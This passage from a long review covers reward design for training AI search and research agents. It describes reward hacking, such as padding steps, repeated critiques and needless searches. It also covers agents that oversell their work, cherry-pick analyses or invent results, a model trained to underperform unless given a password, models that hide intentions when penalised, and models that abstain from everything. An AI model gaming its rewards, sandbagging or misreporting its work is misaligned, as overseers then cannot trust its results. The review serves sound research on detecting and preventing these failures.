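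Right answers that the agent's searches did not support are common in training. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained search agents on 9,000 questions with a widely used 2018 copy of Wikipedia. For 3,321 of the questions, the copy lacked documents needed for the answer. Agents trained with Search-R1, a common method that rewards only the final answer, still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. On 866 of them, some attempts were right and others wrong, so GRPO reinforced whatever searches the right attempts had made. Adding the missing documents raised test scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did.

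### Origins in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong final answers and, among the solutions with a right final answer, those in which human raters found a wrong step.

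| Training | How the final solution was picked from 96 | Wrong final answers | Right answer, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
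| Human solutions, then step scores | Reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Much of the improvement from 12.4% to 3.8% seems to come from starting with human-written solutions, although people usually cite it as evidence for step rewards. The fourth row reached 3.7% without any human labels on the model's own steps. The figures are also noisy, since the 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters have to find an error and 22.8% if one is enough.

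*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels than earlier work. People marked 800,000 solution steps as right, wrong or unclear, and a reward model learned to predict those marks. The reward model then picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. Its pick was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different data, but supervising the steps also gave better results in a smaller comparison with matched data.

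Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a reward model better at picking solutions, but they didn't train the policy on the model's scores. That would be a harder test, because the policy could learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also cautions that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

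Later theory weakened the case for step labels without removing it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, if the training data cover the relevant situations well enough, learning from outcomes takes more examples than learning from steps by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio of about *n*/ln *n* for a chain of *n* steps, so outcome supervision would need about 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. It recommends process supervision only where someone can verify that the chain has no redundant steps, but most investigations have many.

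### How policies inflate step scores

When developers trained policies on step scores, the policies learned to change the number of steps. The solutions in the table are invented, and each correct step scores 1 and each wrong step scores 0.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Average | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one wrong | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The same, plus ten trivial correct steps | 14 | 0.93 | 0 |
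| Everything in one step, error missed by the judge | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

*ScalePRM* (2025) reports both tricks in real training. When 40% of the reward came from the average step score, the model split simple operations into many tiny steps. Under a different formula, it put the whole solution into a single step. Without strict format rules, it also appended unrelated problems that it had already solved. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites several studies in which models added correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right.

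*Stop Summation* (2025) found that rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores led it to write more thinking steps and fewer solution steps. It proposes scoring a solution by its worst step, so adding steps can't raise the score. This suits proofs, where one error invalidates the result, better than investigations, where a search that finds nothing isn't an error. An agent scored by its worst search would stop trying searches that might find nothing.

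Models can also inflate the score by repeating themselves. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned a process reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repeated arguments first.

### What to reward in a search

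An obvious step to reward is a query that finds new evidence. Software can measure novelty by checking how many of the retrieved documents the agent has already seen. But an agent can easily earn a reward for novelty alone, since irrelevant queries also return new documents. *SmartSearch* (2026) therefore scores queries for usefulness as well, and a smaller model rewrites the poor ones. *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) treats the question as a network of people, places and facts leading to the answer, and rewards the agent for retrieving and citing those closer to the answer. This method requires the network to be mapped before training starts.

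Retrieving a document doesn't mean the agent has used it. A log can record whether the agent opened a page, but opening pages is as easy as searching for them. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the agent pick out the relevant passages in a separate step and scores that choice. Another test is whether the agent acts differently after reading. *InfoPO* applies this test to questions the agent asks a user, giving credit when a reply measurably changes the agent's later actions. But a change isn't always an improvement, and an agent that reversed its plan after every reply would score well.

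A grader can reward citations by checking whether each cited passage supports its claim. The easiest way to pass is to make many small claims that repeat the source almost word for word. An agent can also write its answer from memory and look for citations afterwards. Counting a citation only if the agent opened the source before making the claim would discourage this, though the agent could still open sources without using them to form its answer. The grader also can't tell from the passage whether the source is right, so a claim supported by a mistaken source would pass.

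None of these rewards specifically encourages a search for contrary evidence. A fixed bonus for such searches would favour weak ones that barely change the agent's view. It is better to reward a search according to how much it could improve the forecast. Suppose an agent is 80% sure of an answer and can consult one of two sources. The first will move it to either 82% or 75%, and the second to either 90% or 40%. Consulting the first improves the expected Brier score by 0.001 and consulting the second improves it by 0.04, even though the second confirms the agent's view four times out of five.

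The last decision to reward is when to stop investigating. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to answer questions about pictures, and reduced the reward for a right answer if the model had searched at all. About two-thirds of the training questions required a search. The trained model did as well as a model more than four times its size that always searched, and it made over 30% fewer search calls. However, a model earns the most under this reward by answering correctly from memory. The penalty saves money on searches, but it discourages the model from testing what it already believes, because checking a belief that turns out to be right lowers the reward.

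The step reward that Sin and colleagues used for their lazy agents suits truth-seeking better, but it needs a simulator, which few investigations have. Without a simulator, a designer can combine a small penalty per search with a reward for improving the forecast.

### Rewarding good questions to a user

Sometimes only the user has the missing evidence. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for asking about it. The model was given professional writing tasks from 25 fields, such as medicine and law, but saw only the goal and the basic facts. The recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document were hidden from it. A second model, which could see everything, played the user.

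The policy could ask up to five questions. After each one, the simulated user listed the hidden sentences it would rely on to answer. The evidence-sentence reward was 1 if the list contained at least one hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. This reward gave the policy feedback after every question, without anyone grading a long document.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and had GPT-4o write all the documents, so differences between documents reflected the questions. An AI judge checked each document against the hidden requirements. Training raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.65, while imitating invented conversations lowered it to 0.46. The improvement was largest in the humanities, from 0.45 to 0.71, and smallest in technology, from 0.48 to 0.53.

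As written, the formula doesn't check whether an earlier question has already revealed the same sentence, so asking one successful question five times earns 5, as much as asking five questions that each reveal something new. The higher document scores suggest that the model did more than repeat questions, but it might learn to repeat them with longer training. Rewarding each hidden sentence only once would remove that incentive. The model could still ask vague questions such as "What else should I know?", which a simulated user will answer more patiently than a real one.

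### A step reward that extra steps can't inflate

If the outcome is known, the designer can reward each step with the change it makes to the forecast score. For example, an agent might make three searches, after which the probability it assigns to the true outcome goes from 0.50 to 0.60, then 0.55, then 0.80.

| After | Belief in the true outcome | Brier loss | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
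| Start | 0.50 | 0.2500 | |
| First search | 0.60 | 0.1600 | +0.0900 |
| Second search | 0.55 | 0.2025 | −0.0425 |
| Third search | 0.80 | 0.0400 | +0.1625 |
| Total | | | +0.2100 |

The total reward is the first loss minus the last, regardless of the number of steps. A search that doesn't change the agent's belief earns 0. If the agent's belief falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and then returns to 0.60, the negative and positive rewards cancel. If a designer removed the negative rewards to avoid discouraging the agent, it would gain 0.0425 each time its belief went down and came back up.

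This is a case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 as a way to give a learner extra rewards along the way without changing which policy is best. Their method assigns a value, called a potential, to every situation, and rewards each step with the potential after it minus the potential before it. If the designer discounts later rewards, they must also multiply the later potential by the same discount. Here the potential is the negative of the current Brier loss. If every attempt at a question starts from the same belief, the total rewards rank the attempts exactly as their final scores would. The best policy is then the same as under an outcome reward such as AlphaBet's, but the policy gets feedback after every search.

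The guarantee applies to the total reward, so training has to credit each step with its own reward plus all later rewards. The three searches then get 0.21, 0.12 and 0.1625. If each search got only its own reward, one that found the name of the right archive would get nothing, because the belief changes only when the agent reads the archive's contents.

The second search lost reward, though it may have been a sensible search that happened to turn up misleading evidence. The agent that trusted the parish register would lose reward in the same way. This reward can therefore penalize a sound search on a single question, but such losses average out over many questions, because evidence improves the expected score of an agent that weighs it properly.

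### Reading what the agent believes

The method also needs a reliable measure of the agent's belief after each step. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to credit steps, names this as the main limitation of such rewards. The simplest approach is to ask the agent for a probability. But if improvement is measured from the agent's first answer, the agent can increase its reward by misstating it. If its true belief is 50%, claiming certainty in either direction raises its expected starting loss from 0.25 to 0.50, which leaves more room to improve. The designer should instead fix the starting belief, for example at the base rate.

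*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measures the belief using the model's internal probabilities. After each search, the method, IGPO, inserts a sentence stating that there is now enough information, followed by the true answer. It then scores that answer by the probability the model assigns to it, averaged over its tokens. The reward for the search is the rise in this score. The score can be much higher than the probability of the whole answer. If each token of a four-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.5, but the whole answer has a probability of about 0.06.

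IGPO also rewards a change in the policy's probability rather than in a proper score. This favours overconfidence, as does scoring forecasts by their distance from the outcome. The policy could raise its probability by writing confident reasoning before it has good evidence.

*CIGPO* (2026) takes the reading from a frozen copy of the model, based on the question and the evidence read so far, so training can't make the reader overconfident. It rewards each search by the change in log probability, which comes from a proper score. The logarithm creates a different imbalance, because a search that raises the probability from 0.1% to 1% earns 2.3, while one that raises it from 50% to 100% earns 0.7 and a perfect final answer earns only 1. Using a frozen reader rewards the policy for finding better evidence, which addresses the information gap, but the designer still needs to score the policy's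 own final forecast to address the reporting gap.

Zhang and colleagues score each step without measuring beliefs. They have a model finish the investigation from that step several times, then average the scores of the final answers, with a discount for longer routes. This measures how promising the investigation is at that step, but each measurement requires running the investigation to the end several times.

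### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested IGPO on seven sets of factual questions, using agents that could search Google and had up to ten turns. Scores are the average word overlap with the correct answer, in per cent.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Change in belief only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

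Wang and colleagues think the smaller model gained more because it often fails every attempt at a question. It then learns nothing from the final-answer reward, but the belief reward can still show which searches helped. They also conclude from the middle row that their reward isn't open to reward hacking. The run shows only that training didn't collapse, because accuracy is a poor measure of whether the agent had begun to make pointless searches.

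An independent comparison by Zhao and colleagues was less favourable. They rebuilt IGPO and two other step-based methods, GiGPO and Tree-GRPO, in the same software as Search-R1. GiGPO finds similar situations in different attempts and compares what the agent did next. Tree-GRPO branches an attempt at intermediate points and compares the branches. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers, averaged over five benchmarks. The models had already learned the "familiar" format for calling tools, while the "simple" format was new to them.

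| Model and format | Final answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, familiar | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, familiar | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, simple | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, simple | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Rewarding only the final answer worked best in three of the five settings. IGPO did worst on the base model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions and ended up making exactly one search per question. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this model's probabilities were too unreliable to show which searches helped. Their agents also had only four turns and a local copy of Wikipedia, so identifying which steps mattered was less important than in the original study.

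Zhang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for step rewards. Their agent beat Search-R1 after training on about 5,000 questions, compared with 90,000 for Search-R1. But their agent learned from investigations produced by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from scoring the steps.

### Searches for show and graders with habits

Zhao and colleagues also examined the searches on 2,000 questions with known supporting documents. At each step, they compared the trained agent's query with the one the untrained model would have written from the same search history.

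| Training | Searches per question | Supporting documents found per step, untrained → trained | Documents already seen, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 2.0 | 41.7% → 37.2% | 7.9% → 4.2% |
| GiGPO | 1.7 | 40.0% → 49.6% | 7.6% → 10.5% |
| IGPO | 3.0 | 43.6% → 43.1% | 36.0% → 40.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.1 | 42.6% → 39.8% | 8.7% → 26.5% |

The agent trained with IGPO searched the most, and 40% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results. Much of that repetition comes from searching after the useful documents have run out, since 36% of what the untrained model would have retrieved at the same points was also repeated. Zhao and colleagues attribute the extra searching to questions the agent gets wrong, where the final answer receives little reward and the rewards for individual steps outweigh it.

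IGPO's formula may add to the problem. It subtracts the average reward of all turns in the group from each turn's reward, so gains and losses no longer cancel as they do in potential-based shaping. A search that changes nothing then scores above average when that average is negative, which rewards extra searches, while a positive average penalizes them. To keep the protection against padding, a designer has to leave the step rewards uncentred or subtract a single baseline from each attempt's total.

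Having a judge score the steps creates other biases. CriticSearch, a method described in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, uses a critic that sees the correct answer and the whole investigation before scoring each turn, so it could easily mark down the visit to the county archive as a mistake. Other methods compare the agent's steps with a reference route. If the reference finds the date of the fire in newspapers, an agent that finds it in insurance records may get little credit, even though an independent source would be especially valuable. A judge trained on examples of good practice can also prefer familiar methods. Penalising what a model writes in its visible reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

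### The case for rewarding only the outcome

Every step reward reflects an assumption about how to investigate, and the policy learns that assumption along with the task. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent trained with GiGPO wrote better queries but stopped sooner, while the agent trained with IGPO kept going and repeated itself. Only the agent rewarded solely for final answers made less repetitive searches as training progressed. With only an outcome reward, AlphaBet also learned to gather somewhat better evidence. Scoring only final answers also takes fewer resources and leaves the designer with fewer formulas to justify.

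Supporters of step rewards reply that this works only if some attempts succeed. On hard questions all of them may fail. Feedback on the steps can then help considerably, as it did for Wang and colleagues' smaller model, which gained 15 points. The outcome of a longer investigation also reveals less about any one step. Most of the search benchmarks that Zhao and colleagues used need only a few searches, so they favour the simpler reward.

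The steps matter as well as the accuracy of the answer, because a user who can't check the answer has to rely on the reasoning and sources that come with it. In the mathematics experiments, sets of solutions with similar rates of right answers could differ greatly in how many contained a wrong step. When a question has no known outcome, judging the steps may be the only option, but the judge then has nothing to test its standards against.

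Some designers combine step and outcome rewards by rewarding good steps only when the result is also right. The survey of reward models lists one such method for programming tasks, which gives credit for reasoning only if the program works. This prevents a policy from earning step rewards when its answer is wrong, but it would also give no reward to the agent that read the parish register.

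## Rewarding negative results, admitted failure and "I don't know"

An agent that can't find out when a village church burned down should say so. But if the answer key gives 1 for the right year and 0 for everything else, the agent scores better on average by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

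Some of these errors start when a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the tests that developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit at most. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, and doubt that adding more tests for false statements would help much.

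### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model has probability *q* of being right, its expected score from answering is *q* − λ(1 − *q*). This is positive only if *q* is above λ/(1 + λ), so with a penalty of 1 the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

The designer can move the threshold to *t* by setting the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that would put the threshold at 67%. They suggest stating the threshold in the question, so that the same model can serve someone who wants a best guess and someone who must avoid mistakes.

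*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with the simplest version of this reward: 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. It used standard GRPO and factual questions from the CRAG benchmark, with retrieved documents for the models to read. It also varied the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability *q* of being right earns 2*q* − 1 on average, so each abstention reward implies a different threshold for *q* above which answering earns more than abstaining. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG.

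| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The neutral reward for abstaining halved the share of wrong answers compared with treating abstention as an error, and lowered the share of right ones by less than 4 percentage points. Averaged over CRAG and three other benchmarks, it lowered the share of wrong answers by 29 points and the share of right ones by 8. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the neutral reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with −1 for abstaining got nearly all of them wrong.

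Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because it gives the largest difference between the shares of right and wrong answers. But that measure also counts an abstention as 0, so it favours the reward that does the same. If a user thinks "I don't know" is worth half a right answer, the last row scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. The change between the last two rows also roughly matches what the thresholds predict. Abstentions rise by 9.7 points and right answers fall by 6.1, so roughly 63% of the withheld answers would have been right.

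The choice of checker matters as much as the reward values. When Wei and colleagues replaced the AI judge with a simple rule-based one, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right, probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only half of all correct answers, a model that is 90% sure has a 45% chance of earning the reward, so it does better to abstain.

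*TIAR* (2026) objects that this reward fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the question is. It proposes a reward of 1 − 2*q* for abstaining, with *q* estimated from the model's success rate on the question. Abstaining then earns 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right. This strengthens the incentive to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but the threshold stays at 50%, where the reward for abstaining equals the expected reward for answering, 2*q* − 1.

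### How training can lose the threshold

A model trained to answer only when it is at least 90% confident may still answer at 50%. When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer cancels out in any group with only two different rewards. For example, if half the attempts are wrong and half say "I don't know", the wrong answers get an advantage of −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty is 1 (for a 50% threshold) or 9 (for a 90% threshold). This doesn't hurt TruthRL, which uses a penalty of 1.

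*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* uses this to explain why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. Few groups contained right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, so the size of the penalty rarely affected training. The paper removes the division. Large penalties then dominate training, so it also scales down all the rewards at high thresholds, gently at first and more strongly later. Scaling them together does not change the threshold.

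With this method, a small model, Qwen3-4B, did respond to the threshold in its prompt. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model abstained on more questions (from about 19% to 49%), and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the 90% threshold, it was therefore still wrong on about 19% of the questions it answered, nearly twice the 10% allowed.

Training can also produce a model that refuses everything. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the model's tendency to answer being partly shared across questions. If answering every question earns negative reward on average, training lowers that tendency everywhere, including on questions the model can solve. Once the model hardly ever answers, it has few chances to learn that some answers would earn reward. Developers usually add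 a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its corrective effect weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero as this happens, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

In their experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training updates. The proofs cover simplified policies, and ordinary language models don't meet some of their conditions. The collapse isn't inevitable. Without retrieved documents, the Qwen2.5-7B model in the TruthRL study started with more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG (48.1% against 30.6%). After training, it still answered a third of the questions, and most of those answers were right.

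Che and colleagues recommend not training the model to decide when to abstain. The model always gives an answer and a confidence, and a reward like RLCR's trains both. Software then shows "I don't know" whenever the stated confidence is below the user's threshold. The user can change that threshold without retraining the model.

### Rewarding a confession separately

Besides saying "I don't know", an agent may have to admit that it skipped a test or broke an instruction. Rewarding the finished work discourages such admissions. For example, if the agent gets a reward of 1 for a hidden shortcut and 0 for an admitted one, plus a bonus of 0.3 for honesty, it still does better by hiding the shortcut.

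In December 2025 OpenAI published a method called confessions, which avoids this trade-off. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on its own shortcomings. The reward for that report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models had low false negative rates: they seldom misbehaved without confessing.

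The method leaves the reward for the shortcut in place, so it detects bad behaviour without discouraging it. If a developer started lowering the answer's reward because of what the model confessed, the model would again have a reason to hide things. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed. The method should still suit apparent-success-seeking fairly well, because the models Greenblatt described oversold their work but usually admitted the truth when he asked.

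A model can achieve a low false negative rate by confessing to everything, so the rate of false confessions matters too. Suppose a model misbehaves in 50 of 1,000 answers, confesses in 90% of those cases, and falsely confesses in 5% of the others. That gives 45 true confessions and about 48 false ones, so a reviewer who checks them all wastes about half the effort.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found such false confessions at Anthropic. They had trained a Claude model to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they let the model continue the conversation after giving a solution, its continuations described 77% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but also 40% of its right ones.

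The main experiment tested whether general honesty training carries over to lies that the trainers don't know about. It used five settings in which models gave false answers and there was evidence that they knew the answers were false. Training the models on unrelated examples, in which the prompts encouraged deception but the replies were honest, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. The researchers had built three of the five models to lie or hide something, so the figures may not hold for models that learned to mislead in ordinary training.

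A related method uses no reward. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models on examples in which the models made factual errors and then admitted them. The trained models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned, even when the prompt pressed them to conceal these. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in a small set of added weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main work. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does that work, whereas confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, separate honest personalities did worse than plain honesty training.

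No independent replication of the confessions work seems to have appeared by November 2026, nor any public account of its use in a deployed model. Even after such training, some models might confess only when they expect someone to grade the confession. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) taught different beliefs about what their grader rewarded to models from the line that led to OpenAI's o3. A model from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks.

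### Accepting a study before its results

Human researchers face a similar problem because journals prefer studies that find something. A researcher who looks carefully and finds nothing may end up without a paper. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. At these rates, if half of all trials were positive, 67% of published trials would be positive.

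A registered report removes a journal's preference for positive results. Researchers submit their question and method before they collect any data, and reviewers judge the plan. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish whatever the study finds, provided the researchers follow it. The idea is older than the recent worries about unreliable psychology. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot found in *Registered reports* (2019) that a parapsychology journal had started a version of it in the mid-1970s.

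*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested had a positive result in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the difference.

Journals' preference for positive results probably doesn't explain the whole gap between registered reports, where 44% of results were positive, and other papers, where 96% were. To produce that gap alone, journals would have to accept positive results about thirty times as readily as negative ones. Researchers may also choose the registered format for hypotheses they doubt. *Preregistration in practice* lists two other comparisons with smaller gaps, of 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. Besides registered reports, these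 comparisons included studies whose authors had registered a plan without any promise of publication from a journal.

Someone training a research agent can copy this arrangement by having a judge score the plan before the agent sees any data, then giving the agent the same reward for carrying out the plan whatever it finds. This is a form of step reward, and it depends on the agent not seeing the data early. In training, the designer can withhold the data until the agent has filed its plan. Outside training, an agent may be able to run the analysis first and register it afterwards. For studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet, so that nobody can try the analysis on it beforehand.

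### What research agents report

Selective reporting is easier for an agent than for a person, because an agent can run another analysis with almost no effort. If a treatment has no effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes a company's agent that helps staff run experiments on users. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended dropping the readings from unfavourable days. Some people asked it whether any seven-day period was significant, and it occasionally found them one. The company now audits finished sessions for such requests.

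Agents also misreport their work when nobody has asked them to slant it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) covers four attempts at autonomous research in which the models consistently reported success despite clear failures. The paper attributes this partly to the agents reading their own earlier summaries instead of the raw logs when they evaluated the output. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

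The evidence is mixed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told two coding agents to pick, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, though the second increase could be chance. The instruction affected the first agent's written verdict more than its estimates, so a reward based only on the estimates would miss the change in the verdict.

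In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), 7 of 11 people asked beforehand expected the agents to cherry-pick or search for significance. The researchers read all the code and raw model calls and found that the agents instead started with marketable claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. (*Beyond fabrication* counts this study as a sign of selective reporting, which doesn't fit the study's findings.) Some collaborators complained that the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which they considered rather like reward hacking.

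None of these studies offers a training reward that discourages selective reporting, and none seems to have been published elsewhere. A designer could start by having software compare the number of analyses in the agent's log with the number in its report. That would expose undisclosed analyses, but not a null result that the agent reported without testing properly.

### The lazy null

Suppose an agent has 100 hypotheses to assess, and 20 of them are true. If it reports "no effect" every time without running a test, it is right 80 times. A reward for negative results would give it credit for this, and so would a reward for accuracy.

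A better measure is how much the agent improves on someone who knows only the base rate. That person would state 20% for every hypothesis and have an average Brier loss of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, so the agent's reward is 0.16 minus its own loss.

Now suppose the agent can run a test with 80% power, meaning that it detects 80% of true effects, and a 5% false positive rate. It gets 16 true positives and 4 false ones, so after a positive result it should report an 80% chance that the effect is real. Of the 80 negative results, 4 missed a true effect, so after a negative result it should report 5%.

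| What the agent does | Right about | Brier loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports "no effect" with certainty, untested | 80 of 100 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| Reports 20% every time, untested | 80 of 100 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Tests, then reports 80% or 5% | 92 of 100 | 0.07 | +0.09 |

For a fixed list of hypotheses, subtracting the base rate's loss doesn't change how attempts rank under GRPO. It can change the ranking when the agent chooses how many reports to write. Suppose the agent has time for either 100 tests or 1,000 untested denials. If the reward counts right answers, the tests score 92 and the denials 800. With the base rate's loss subtracted, the tests score 9 in total and the denials −40.

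The reward also depends on the quality of the test, so an agent can't earn much by running a weak test and reporting that it found nothing. With 20% power, a negative result lowers the justified belief only from 20% to about 17%, and testing earns 0.008 per hypothesis overall.

The average reward is the squared change in belief, so a positive result still earns far more (0.36) than a negative one (0.0225). If the agent could leave hypotheses out of its report without penalty, it could hide all 80 negative results and keep four-fifths of its reward. The designer therefore has to settle the list of hypotheses before testing starts, as a registered report does, and score every hypothesis on it.

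### Where the truth comes from

To calculate these scores, the designer must know which 20 hypotheses are true. The agent's own test can't determine this, because its false positives would then count as discoveries. The designer could instead plant the effects, for example by generating datasets in which 20% of the possible relationships are real. But the agent may learn to recognise how the designer plants them, and it may assume the same 20% in fields where the base rate is different.

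The other solution is to wait for an independent replication, which can also be wrong. If the replication is as good as the agent's test and its errors are independent, it confirms only 65% of the agent's positive results. The agent then earns the most by reporting 65% confidence when the evidence supports 80%, and the reward for testing falls from 0.09 to 0.05. A much larger replication would bring these figures closer to 80% and 0.09.

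Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used planted errors to study something close to the lazy null. They gave models short Python programs, half of which contained a deliberate bug. A model that answered "correct" always earned *b*, without any check, and no test can prove that a program has no bugs. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input on which the program fails, and it earned *r* if software confirmed the failure.

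Looking for a bug earns the model more on average than answering "correct" without checking when *pr* is greater than *b*, where *p* is the probability that the input it proposes makes the code fail, *r* is the reward for a confirmed bug and *b* is the reward for an unchecked "correct". For one of the code models *p* was 0.735, so *r* had to be at least 1.36 times *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions, including logic problems and school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". Most runs well below the threshold ended with the model bluffing nearly every time, but no run above it did.

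The reward for finding bugs can also be set too high. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models labelled only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. Training on the buggy programs had pushed the models towards calling every program buggy, even though a false alarm earned nothing.

Because practice raises *p*, a designer can start with a large reward for confirmed findings and reduce it later. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the reward was at its final level from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended no higher than 47%. In a run on the easier logic problems where honesty had collapsed, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before the training could still identify the right verdict.

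## Testing whether a reward has been gamed

A reward curve can rise because a policy is getting better at the task or better at gaming the reward. To tell which, a developer needs evidence that wasn't used to calculate the reward. Six checks can provide it, and it makes sense to start with those whose results are easiest to interpret.

### Reward against accuracy

The developer sets aside tasks with known answers, keeps those answers out of training, and tests every saved version of the policy on those tasks. If reward and accuracy rise together, the reward is probably working. If reward rises while accuracy stays flat, the policy may be learning to persuade, as Wen and colleagues reported. If reward rises and accuracy falls, the developer should stop training and go back to an earlier version. Kenton and colleagues saw this last pattern when they trained on a judge alone, and the judge's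 Matthews correlation also fell.

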